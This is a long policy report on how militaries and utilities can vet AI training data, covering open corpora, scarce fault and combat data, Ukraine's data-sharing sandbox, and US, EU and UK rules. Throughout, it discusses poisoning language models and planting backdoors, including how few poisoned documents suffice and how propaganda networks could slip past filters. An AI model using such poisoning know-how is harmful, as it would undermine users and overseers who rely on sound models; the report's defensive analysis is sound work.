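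The list of news sources includes Tasnim, an Iranian agency with close links to the Revolutionary Guards, because it publishes under a Creative Commons licence. No military reviewer would have chosen it as a trusted source, though news makes up only 0.04% of the mixture. Removing everything that strangers or foreign states can write would shrink the collection considerably, and nobody has measured how much less capable Comma would be without that text. A security-vetted model would probably score lower than Comma does.

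Bommarito and colleagues came closer to traceability. For each of their 132 million documents, they keep the original file, its source, its licence and a cryptographic hash, and they link the final training text back to that file. An engineer could trace a passage in the training set back to, for example, a 1951 handbook for loggers. They left out Wikipedia because its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to credit its authors and share the result on the same terms. Leaving it out also closes one of the poisoning routes that Carlini and colleagues found.

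The copyright checks have proved difficult. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone republishes another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant. They excluded several large sources for this reason, including OpenAlex, a research-paper catalogue that Langlais and colleagues relied on. Bommarito and colleagues say that even a brief look at Common Corpus turns up a significant amount of restricted material. These groups wanted the same kind of clean data and published their methods, but they still disagree about what is clean. Agreeing on which data is free of poison would be harder, because attackers try to hide it, whereas most wrong licences are honest mistakes.

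Levine and colleagues had an even simpler rule, to admit nothing written after 1930, but their filter still let some modern text through. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he signed. The current version can still produce some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern text got in because some library records had wrong dates and some old books had later introductions. A few leaked facts do little harm in a history experiment, but the same rate of failure could let in enough poisoned text to create a simple backdoor.

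Models trained on the web also helped prepare the supposedly separate data. Langlais and colleagues corrected badly scanned text with a model built on Meta's Llama 3, and say that it works more like a rewriting tool on very damaged pages. Levine and colleagues avoided modern transcription models, which added modern facts to old pages, but during post-training they used two of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and write conversations with it. A buyer who wanted no web influence would have to ask about every such tool as well as the documents.

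Reading all the training data would take a very large but perhaps not impossible staff. If four tokens make three words and a person reads 250 words a minute, the 460 billion tokens of the filtered Common Pile would take about 23 million hours to read, or 11,500 people working for a year. The 15 trillion tokens of a modern web-trained model would take 375,000 people a year. Readers could remove obvious propaganda and strange repeated phrases but would still miss poisoned text that looks normal.

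### Apertus, a web-trained model with a public record

Apertus, which a group of Swiss universities and research institutions released in 2025, falls between these collections and an ordinary commercial model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The larger version had 214 training tokens per parameter, about ten times the yardstick. The pretraining text still comes from the web, but the developers published intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that reproduce the text.

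Apertus's developers report that it comes close to the best results among fully open models on multilingual tests and sometimes beats models whose developers released only the parameters. Apertus is the strongest evidence that a developer can disclose its training data without giving up the web's breadth. An outside investigator who learned of a poisoned website could rebuild the training set and search it, which is impossible with most commercial models.

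The developers excluded sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied opt-outs from January 2025 to pages collected years earlier. This may slightly worsen the security problem. According to Langlais and colleagues, crawling restrictions affect the best-maintained sources most. Propaganda sites such as those in the Pravda network have no reason to opt out, so their share of the remaining text would rise.

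To stop Apertus from reproducing its training text, the developers used a method that skips some tokens when calculating the training error. The method prevented word-for-word recall even of passages repeated 128 times during training. Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on such recall, so it might work less well on a model trained this way.

The developers also added synthetic text to the training data for research on poisoning and memorisation, and released a dataset of "poison and canaries" (canaries are marked passages that researchers plant to look for later). Outside researchers can therefore try something like the harmless-backdoor test that Zhang and colleagues proposed, on a model ten times the size of their largest.

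### Three ways to build a specialist model

An organisation that wants a model for its field can train one from scratch on the field's documents, take a web-trained model and train it further, or filter a web corpus heavily before training. The choice affects both how well the model works and what the organisation can know about the training data.

BloombergGPT is the best-known early attempt at training from scratch. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg built a 50-billion-parameter model from 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from its own archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text. By the yardstick of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the financial text alone would have been enough for a model with only 18 billion parameters. Bloomberg has an unusually large archive, with more usable text than most armies or utilities have, but it still got nearly half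 of its training data elsewhere, including from the web.

Training an existing model further takes far less data than training one from scratch. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a military model made by training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. It can run on a device with no network connection. Its makers report that it matched or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on four sets of military questions covering ground combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The exceptions were one result in medicine and one in general knowledge, each at a single setting for how long the model reasons. Its scores on general tests were not significantly lower than gpt-oss-20b's, except in school mathematics at the lowest reasoning setting.

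The model's makers wrote the test sets, and questions drawn from the same sort of documents as the training records would favour their model. Still, the result is plausible for questions about doctrine and procedure, where 1.6 million relevant records could matter more than general ability. The result offers little support for training only on vetted data, because most of what the model learned came from OpenAI's pretraining, which the makers could not inspect. A backdoor in the base model could also survive the makers' further training.

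*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested heavy filtering of pretraining data. The researchers removed text related to biological weapons and trained new models on the rest. The filtered models were much more resistant to later attempts to teach them the missing material than models that relied on post-training safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Removing one subject from a large corpus therefore seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities, and can have a lasting effect.

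Poisoned text is harder to filter out than dangerous biology, which was the target of the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Experts can describe dangerous biology in advance, but a backdoor's trigger could appear in a text on any subject, such as gardening. Filtering would work better against a known disinformation campaign than an unknown backdoor, though it may also remove knowledge that a military user needs, as Tilde's deletion of Russian articles about war did. Vetting training data, by filtering or any other method, also doesn't control what users give a model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information that a user provided.

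### Which tasks need the web's breadth

The evidence suggests that a model needs far less text to handle language than to know about the world. A modest model trained on vetted documents should be able to find a clause in a contract, extract part numbers from maintenance reports, sort messages by subject or summarise a document. These tasks depend mainly on understanding the text the model is given, and talkie learned to do this roughly as well as its web-trained twin. The model can retrieve the facts it needs from the organisation's own manuals. No one has yet shown that a vetted model does this reliably in a working plant or headquarters, and talkie's makers don't claim that it can.

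Comma did as well on technical and scientific questions as web-trained models with the same amount of training, because research papers, textbooks and government reports cover these subjects thoroughly. Programming ability seems to depend more on a large supply of code than on ordinary web pages. That code comes from public repositories, though, so excluding text that strangers can write would probably weaken a programming assistant more than a legal one.

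The web seems hardest to replace for informal writing and for subjects that keep changing. Comma's weakness on everyday situations came from missing blogs, tutorials and hobby sites. An intelligence analyst would run into the same gap when using a model to follow slang on foreign social media, recognise a joke or connect this month's rumours with last year's. Official archives contain little of that writing, and in small languages they may contain almost none. Outsiders can also plant text most easily in these informal, fast-changing parts of the web, so the users who gain most from web data take on the most risk from it.

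Planning and open-ended analysis are the hardest tasks to judge. They draw on knowledge from many fields at once, and the large gap between Comma and Qwen3 on exam questions suggests a vetted model would do much worse. But Qwen3 also had 36 times as much training, so the gap doesn't reflect the difference in data alone, and the largest model here that learned without web pages, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. A defence ministry could settle much of the question by repeating talkie's twin experiment with modern text. It would train two otherwise identical models, one on vetted documents and one on the web, give both the same manuals to consult, and compare their work on tasks its staff do.

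## The shortage of military and infrastructure data

A defence ministry that wants to train a language model without web data can start from public archives of laws, research papers and old books. Narrow models that recognise tanks or warn of pump failures need images and sensor readings instead, most of which must come from the organisations that own the cameras and pumps. These organisations hold vast records, but very little of that data is useful for training.

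American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, according to *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026). The chief technology officer of the US Naval Surface Forces has said that the Navy captures only "minuscule percentages" of it, too little to train a model. Sending all of it ashore in real time would take a constant connection of about 14 gigabits a second. Even if the Navy kept everything, most of the data would come from uneventful days.

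### How 876,000 hours become a dozen examples

Suppose a utility runs 100 pumps, and each one breaks down on average once in 10,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the utility can expect

100 × 8,760 / 10,000 = 87.6, or about 88 faults a year

That sounds like a fair number until the engineers start dividing it up:

| Examples available after one year | Faults |
|---|---|
| All 100 pumps | 88 |
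| One of five pump designs, with 20 pumps each | about 18 |
| The same design, after holding back a third for testing | 12 |
| One of three kinds of fault in that design | 4 |

Over the same year the pumps run for 876,000 hours, nearly all of them normal. More normal readings help a model recognize normal operation, but they can't help it distinguish a failing bearing from a leaking seal.

The shortage also makes testing less reliable. With six faults held back for each design, a model that catches only 61% of faults in the long run would still catch all six about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To show with similar confidence that a model catches at least 95%, the engineers would need it to catch 59 test faults out of 59, which would take about ten years to collect at six a year. They can use every fault for both training and testing by retraining the model with a different third held back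 each time, but they still have only 18 faults.

The worst events are even rarer. If each pump fails catastrophically once in a million hours on average, the utility has a 42% chance of seeing no such failure in a given year.

Real intrusions into control systems are also hard to study, which is one reason so many researchers use SWaT, the Singapore water-plant dataset. A detector can be trained on normal readings alone, but its developers still need attacks to test it on, and SWaT's 36 staged attacks can't show whether it would detect a hostile state's next one.

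Armies that have not fought a recent war lack data from real combat. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discussed obstacles to military AI. Several of the writers worried that China, which has not fought a war in over four decades, lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons. Exercises supply some data, but they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a system trained on them might behave differently in combat. Bresnick warns that the writers' perceptions may not match reality and that many of them had limited access to sensitive programmes. Their limited access hardly matters here, because the date of China's last war is public knowledge.

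### Plenty of footage, few labels

Ukraine, by contrast, has a large supply of military data. Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024) described OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews and gave Ukraine millions of hours of footage it could use to train AI.

The government's own training collection is separate and much smaller. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes Avengers Labs, a platform built around 5 million annotated frames, mostly from the army's DELTA battle-management system. At 30 frames a second, that would make about 46 hours of video. This somewhat understates the footage covered, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a sensible developer labels frames that are far apart, but it still gives an idea of how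 little of a war's footage anyone has labelled.

Developers complain more about the shortage of well-labeled data than about the supply of video. "Walrus", who builds AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*) that the difficulty is getting enough data that is "properly labeled and cleaned". In his experience, the quality of the labels matters far more than the quality of the model. Merlin Hipp, who founded a German company working in Ukraine, put more weight on volume and said his system had trained on "millions" of videos. The two views are largely compatible, since more footage covers more situations and better labels make each video more useful.

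A model for one type of target needs thousands or tens of thousands of images, according to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a summary of a New York Times report. Another National Guard developer, "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed attack drone at long range is a different task from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that night thermal images need their own training. Dividing each of the ministry's five broad classes of target by day and night, summer and winter, and near and far gives 40 combinations, with an average of 125,000 frames each. That is ample for a common tank, but the frames won't be spread evenly, and there will be none at first for a vehicle that Russia introduces next month.

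Labelling also takes people who know what they are looking at. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that operators with direct combat experience annotate Ukraine's data. If each frame took 30 seconds to label, 5 million frames would take about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for 26 people. Software can draft many of the labels, but somebody has to correct them.

The clearest public price for labelling this kind of data comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government. In September 2024, NGA asked for bids on Sequoia, its largest labelling effort so far, with a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years (NGA, 2024). The work supports several programmes, including Maven, which finds objects in surveillance images. NGA may spend less than the ceiling, but the full amount spread over seven years would be about $101 million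 a year.

NGA awarded the contract a year later to Enabled Intelligence, as Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reported. The company specialises in labelling for classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. NGA had posted even the full request for bids on a classified site. Because of this secrecy, labellers need a clearance as well as expertise, which leaves fewer people to choose from.

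Some labels remain doubtful no matter who assigns them. An engineer can open a failed pump and see which part broke, but an analyst usually can't inspect a burnt shape behind enemy lines to find out whether it was a missile launcher or a decoy. Some Chinese authors covered in Bresnick's study argued that the confusion of battle and deliberate deception make it hard to label combat data credibly.

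### Records that don't fit together

An organisation may have the data it needs but be unable to find or combine it. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy, whom Bresnick cites, complained that the Chinese military still keeps some data on paper and seldom digitises it, which introduces errors and stops other units from training on it. Other authors said the military keeps poor track of what data it has and that its services struggle to share it.

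The Pentagon had similar trouble. *In Defense of Data*, a College of William & Mary white paper by Waterman and Selene Swanson (not the Army official), drew on interviews with Defense Department employees. It found that the department had no standard way to record where a dataset came from or who had checked and labelled it. Separate groups often compiled similar collections without knowing about each other, inconsistent formats made the results hard to combine, and some projects ran out of money before they were finished. The paper is evidence of how such waste arises, but it dates from around 2020 and may not describe the department today.

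Their remedy was a clearinghouse, an index of existing datasets with a standard form for each, giving its origin, age, method of collection, labelling and the originator's confidence in it. The form is close to the provenance record that advocates of vetted data want. The clearinghouse would also increase the usable supply, because a team can only reuse data that it can find and understand.

Utilities have their own reasons not to share records. A full history of breakdowns could embarrass a company before its regulator, and a record of an intrusion could help the next attacker find a way in. Even companies willing to share may have incompatible logs. A warning vibration that lasts two minutes may be obvious in a log with a reading every second but invisible in one that stores 15-minute averages.

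### Data that goes out of date

Collecting data for years doesn't fully solve the shortage, because old examples lose their value. Steckler and Winter-Levy note that battlefield data becomes less useful as warfare changes. They argue that American and Israeli combat footage, mostly overhead surveillance from operations against weaker opponents, can't substitute for data from a war full of drones.

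Ukraine's developers keep retraining their models for this reason. The Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* describes how its Avengers model continues to be trained on new data to improve detection in harder conditions, such as when crews camouflage their tanks. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that constant updating is Ukraine's advantage.

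Ageing puts a ceiling on how large a useful dataset can grow. Take the pump design with 12 new training faults a year, and suppose that a fifth of the collection becomes obsolete each year as the utility replaces parts and changes how it runs the pumps. The collection stops growing when the losses equal the additions:

0.2 × size = 12, so size = 60

Sixty examples is all the utility will ever have for that design, however long it waits.

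### Training on Ukraine's data without taking it away

Sharing is the remedy with the most public evidence. In March 2026 Ukraine's government adopted a resolution that lets Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train models on battlefield data. They can do so without direct access to the sensitive databases, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reports in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that Ukraine had already built a similar secure environment, the Dataroom, with the American company Palantir. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have trained models there, according to Ukrinform's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data*.

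Britain became the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs under an agreement signed in August 2026. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) says Germany made a similar arrangement for DELTA data in April. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies will work inside a secure perimeter from which they can't download the dataset. It also reports that Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay means that companies get older data. They pay nothing, but Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* says they must license whatever software they develop to the Ukrainian army.

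The ministry reports that a detection system trained on the Avengers data handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This is the best available figure for what the data can do, but the announcement doesn't explain how anyone counted the targets the software missed, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The head of one company that used the platform claims, according to Fakti.bg, that false signals stayed below 5% during training. Neither figure is compared with results from a model trained without the shared data, so the gain from sharing remains unknown. British results will take longer, since the UK Ministry of Defence invited the first proposals only in September (*British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*).

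The arrangement requires a good deal of trust on both sides. Ukraine screens the companies and rejects any that have Russian owners or managers, have businesses in Russia or are under sanctions. This protects the data from the companies but doesn't assure a British buyer that the frames and labels are sound. A company that can't keep a copy of the dataset can't fully inspect it or search an archived version years later. An army that buys a commercial language model is in much the same position.

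The platform could narrow this gap without releasing any frames. For each training run, it could give the company a signed list of the hashes of the frames used. If Ukraine later discovered that an intruder had altered some labels, the company could check whether its model had learned from them. Britain would still have to trust Ukraine to look for such problems and report them.

Ukraine takes a risk too, because the finished models leave the sandbox. According to UNIAN's summary, developers load them into the fire-control computers of drones. An enemy who captured a drone and extracted training images from its model might learn something about Ukrainian operations.

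Steckler and Winter-Levy see the ban on downloads as a source of leverage, because partners have to keep returning for fresh data. That is sensible for Ukraine, but it means a diplomatic quarrel could prevent a partner from updating a weapon's model.

### Simulated and staged examples

Developers who can't collect enough data on faults or battles can try to generate it. Chinese military writers recommend simulating data from several kinds of sensor at once and altering existing examples to enlarge small datasets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reports hopes that generative AI could quickly build combat simulations from plain descriptions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related work from 2023 and 2024 and found a drive to "generate, augment, and fuse"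 more data. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

None of this shows that the generated data works. The articles in Bresnick's study proposed remedies without testing them, and some of the same literature describes simulations as slow, expensive and unlike real war. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that synthetic data is no substitute for real data today but is improving rapidly. CEPA's *Ukraine's World Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* says that no simulation or peacetime exercise can replicate what Ukraine offers. Both claims are informed opinions, but they come from articles about the value of Ukraine's data and aren't based on a measured comparison.

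Simulation should help most where the physics is well understood. An engineer can write equations for a pump with a worn bearing and vary the speed, load and temperature to turn four real examples into 4,000. But all 4,000 will share the engineer's assumptions and omit any kind of wear the engineer left out, so a model tested only on simulated faults will look better than it is. A utility with data on only a few real faults may do best to train on simulated ones and save the real ones for testing.

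The new trust goes to whoever built the simulator or the generating model, since a fault planted there passes into every example it produces.

Staging events is a compromise between simulating them and waiting for them to happen. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), the HALO Trust and UADamage took aerial images during field tests for a project that teaches software to find explosives, and volunteers labelled them, according to UNDP's *AI for demining*. Such images are taken with a real camera and show real soil in real light. If the testers placed the objects themselves, they can also check the volunteers' labels against what they placed. A water company can similarly run an old pump until it fails, though it can't afford to do this often. Staging also can't cover tactics that an enemy has yet to use.

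### Pooling what several owners know

Ukraine's sandbox brings the model to one owner's data. Federated training brings it to many owners' data at once, and the owners share parameter changes but not records.

If ten utilities use the same pump design and each has 12 faults for training and six for testing, together they have 120 for training and 60 for testing. Sixty test faults are just enough to support the claim that the model catches at least 95% of faults. A single utility would need at least a decade to establish this. The gain from pooling would be smaller if the utilities ran their pumps differently, or if one labeled a fault "bearing wear" and another labeled the same kind of fault "vibration". The utilities have to agree on the categories first, and federated training makes disagreements harder to notice because nobody sees everyone's records.

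The participants have to trust one another not to send poisoned parameter changes. They also have to trust whoever combines the changes, because the changes can reveal something about the records used to compute them.

Joint testing needs less trust than joint training. Each utility could run the same finished model on fault records it had held back from training, and report only how many faults it tested and how many the model caught. Testing wouldn't change the model's parameters, so a dishonest utility could falsify the score but couldn't poison the model. Utilities that aren't ready to train together could start with joint testing.

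### Borrowing from a general model or another field

Transfer means adapting a model that has already learned from plentiful data, so the scarce examples only need to cover what is particular to the task. EdgeRunner 20B, the military model from the previous section, was adapted this way on its makers' 1.6 million records and roughly matched GPT-5 on their own questions. Training a comparable model from scratch on those records alone would have been hopeless.

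One British pilot project applies knowledge from the war in Ukraine to site security. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a system that uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. The government plans to install it first at a defence site, to detect protesters and hostile intruders, and says it could later protect railways and energy plants. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate. Soil, traffic and the way people approach a fence differ between a front line and a British railway, so each new site would need its own trial.

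An owner who adapts an existing model also has to trust that starting model. A backdoor in it can partly survive the adaptation, and an owner with only a few dozen examples has little clean data for weakening the backdoor.

Some Chinese authors suggest giving the model human knowledge in a form it can use, so that it relies less on examples of any kind. For a pump, engineers could write down how pressure, flow and power must relate. A reading that breaks this relationship deserves attention even if nobody has recorded such a fault before. An attacker also can't change the relationship by poisoning the training data. However, this works only where people know the rules, and nobody has equations for an enemy's intentions.

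### What vetting costs in examples

Vetting makes each of these shortages somewhat worse. Breaking Defense reported from the Pentagon that the people who prepare the data have to throw out erroneous records before training. They will also throw out some good records, because they cannot tell true records from false ones when the signature is missing.

Suppose the utility trains only on faults confirmed by a repair log, and this excludes a quarter of the 12 it collects each year for one pump design. It now adds nine examples a year while a fifth of the collection goes out of date, so the ceiling falls from 60 examples to 45. If checking also takes a year, each example loses a fifth of its value before anyone uses it, and the ceiling falls to the equivalent of 36. Together, the exclusions and the delay reduce the ceiling by 40%, whether or not any of the data was poisoned.

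The checks also take up the time of the people who make the labels. At 30 seconds a frame, a second independent look at 5 million battlefield frames would take another 26 person-years. In that time, the same staff could label 5 million new frames, which would help the model recognise more vehicles in more conditions. The second look would be useful even if no attacker exists, because it would catch careless mistakes as well as sabotage, but an army short of trained observers has to choose between checking old labels and making new ones.

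Faults are rare enough that the utility can check every one. If checking a fault against the repair log and the broken part takes three hours, checking all 88 of the year's faults takes 264 hours, or about seven weeks of one engineer's time. The utility can check only a sample of the normal hours, because a few false labels do the most damage among rare examples. When the log is missing, the engineer can set the record aside and look for other evidence, such as the replaced part or an invoice, before deleting one of only a dozen examples.

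## What laws and official guidance require of training data

Checking training data takes time and discards usable examples, so many organisations will do it only if a law or a customer requires it. Most of the main American, European and British laws and guidance documents call for someone to manage the risk from unvetted data, but none forbids web-scraped training data or requires a sensitive model to be trained only on vetted data.

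| Instrument | Whom it binds | Evidence of provenance from the supplier | Does it reach a commercial model's pretraining data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI data security, 2025 | Nobody | Assurances about sources and a certificate, both only recommended | Yes, as advice |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1512 | The defence secretary | None specified | Not expressly |
| The same act, section 1513 | The defence secretary, and contractors once the department writes the rules | Left to those rules | Yes, if the Pentagon buys the system |
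| Pentagon contract terms on "unbiased" AI, 2026 | Suppliers of language models | Information about training, if officials ask | Possibly, but for another purpose |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(5) | Makers of high-risk civilian systems, from December 2027 | Records of where the data came from | Unclear |
| UK defence policy JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
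| US nuclear quality rules | Reactor licensees | Records for physical parts | No |

### Advice from the security agencies

The most detailed official advice is in *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Britain and New Zealand. They wrote it for defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and infrastructure operators. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages these organisations to review it.

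The agencies advise developers to use only authoritative sources "to the extent possible" and to record each change to the data in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version. Even a small lasting change, such as cropping a picture, should create a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop and audit the database. A utility could apply all of these steps to its own sensor archive.

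Data crawled from the open web worries the agencies more, because it has no trusted curator. They do not recommend using it if an organisation lacks the resources to check it, at least until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to a rule against scraped data. But a large developer can say it has the resources, and the agencies don't specify how much checking is enough. They concede that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web data, and they call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

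The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. If a developer required 20 sites, an attacker would have to place 5,000 copies to get 250 poisoned documents through, which would stop many amateurs. But the Pravda network, with about 150 sites, could easily meet that requirement, while a pump manual that only its manufacturer publishes would fail it. The agencies also recommend removing duplicates, so the developer would have to count the copies first.

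Many military and infrastructure buyers receive a finished model and never see its training data. NSA and its partners recommend that these buyers get assurances from the developer about its data and sources, and a formal certificate that the training data contained no "known compromised data". The word "known" weakens the certificate considerably, because a developer could honestly sign it with 250 undiscovered poisoned documents in its corpus, even if it had never searched for any. Buyers would learn more from a description of the developer's filters and test results showing how well they work, which the agencies also mention as evidence.

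When only a few examples are poisoned, one remedy the agencies suggest is to add enough clean data to outnumber them, so that the model "forgets" the poison. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this remedy, because extra clean text did not prevent the backdoor created by 250 poisoned documents.

The agencies' rule for telling an attack from ordinary drift is also risky. They say slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack, so the gradual attacks on the pump alarm and the water tank would both look like drift.

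### What Congress ordered for fiscal 2026

Congress legislated on AI security in two adjacent sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The act took effect on 18 December 2025.

Section 1512 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) gave the defence secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to set a department-wide policy on AI cyber-security. The policy must address threats including model tampering, malicious prompts and supply-chain attacks, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). Data poisoning is not on the list, although a poisoned dataset could count as a supply-chain attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1512 as covering data poisoning, but the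 term appears in section 1513 of the statute.

The mix-up matters because the two sections have different deadlines. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, covering risks that include "data poisoning risks" in their supply chains. The secretary then has to amend the Pentagon's contracting rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI*, a law firm's analysis, calls the order "an important first". But Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework and asked only for a progress report within 180 days.

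Section 1513 defines an acquired system to include all the components involved in its development, among them "data used in the development of such system". Read literally, this includes the web pages used to train a commercial language model that the Pentagon buys. But the section applies only to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon. A company that releases an open model for anyone to download has no obligations under it, though a contractor who adapts that model for military use might.

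The section also focuses mainly on protecting what a developer already has. It requires security proportional to the risk of theft or tampering, and the strictest level should resemble the protection of national security systems. That would make it harder for an intruder to alter a stored dataset, but it would not protect against web pages poisoned before they were crawled unless the framework also required developers to check their sources.

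Congress told the department to give priority to the most capable systems, those of most interest to hackers. A small target recogniser might therefore get less attention than a large language model, even if the recogniser's mistakes are deadlier. The proportionality rule could correct this, since tampering with a target recogniser would pose a serious national security risk. The secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which suppliers can use to argue against tracing trillions of tokens.

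### How far the department has got

Section 1512 also required a review of how well the department secures its AI, including gaps in its defences and any new legal powers it needs. Three weeks before the deadline of 31 August 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report on that review as still owed to Congress. It is unclear whether the department has since delivered it, or issued the policy or the framework for contractors.

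Congress wanted the framework to build on existing schemes where feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's programme for checking contractors' computer security. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the programme's second phase, which was due to start in November, and began a review of its burden on companies. The department could still write rules on poisoning, but it is now less certain that it could enforce them through the certification programme.

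In the meantime, guidance from the DoD's chief information officer helps programme managers and system owners adapt cyber-security controls to AI, from acquisition to disposal.

### What contracts can require

Contracting officers can ask about provenance without waiting for the framework. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), officials already ask what data a supplier will train a model on. A supplier who misrepresents the origin or quality of that data risks a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to get paid. This risk gives suppliers a reason to promise as little as they can about their data.

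The Pentagon has mandatory requirements for language models, though they serve a different purpose. In autumn 2026 it told purchasing officials to write the Trump administration's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality into contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials may ask how the supplier trained the model, depending on the use and its risk. A supplier has 15 business days to answer a notice that an output may break the rules.

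Officials could use the same questions to look for poisoning if they asked which websites the data came from and who had checked them. The complaints procedure would be much less useful against a backdoor, because someone has to see the bad output before sending a notice, and a three-week wait is long during a war.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, has its own clause for language models, in force since 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when a model receives or produces government data, and that the contractor is responsible even if another company controls the model. The clause mainly protects the data the government puts into a model and gets out of it. It also requires notice of changes to the model, which could help a customer work out when suspicious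 behaviour first appeared.

GSA's first draft, in March, went further and restricted components that foreign entities had developed or controlled. GSA narrowed those restrictions after companies objected (Legal 500, *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause*, 2026). The Army dropped its AI bill of materials two years earlier under similar pressure. Suppliers have good commercial reasons to resist such demands, and a buyer who wants their newest models has limited power to insist on them.

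### The fiscal 2027 act

Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act by early December 2026. The House approved its version on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The disputes were about military action against Iran and the size of the budget, and had little to do with AI. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain.

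Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, that the Senate's Republican leader had taken a procedural step towards combining the act with a stopgap funding bill. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* reported that lawmakers were still discussing whether to combine the two.

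The AI provisions reported so far in the FY 2027 NDAA focus more on handling incidents and deploying AI quickly than on where data comes from. The House version would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft included a section on rapidly deploying AI models. The Senate committee's version would set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

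A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, which has only been introduced, deals with poisoning more directly. Its text on GovInfo covers poisoning and any compromise of the data supply chain used to train a model provided to the department. Reporting such incidents would let one buyer of a poisoned model warn the others, but only after someone noticed the fault.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the company that makes an AI system, so customers don't have to negotiate for protection. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, an article in a Catalan newspaper, summarises the two relevant provisions. Article 10 requires makers of high-risk systems to verify where their data came from and how they collected it. Article 15(5) requires those systems to withstand attempts to manipulate the training data.

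The Act's wording is less strict than this summary. Makers have to take measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components only "where appropriate", and their datasets have to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". Makers must know and record where their data came from, but it can still come from a web crawl.

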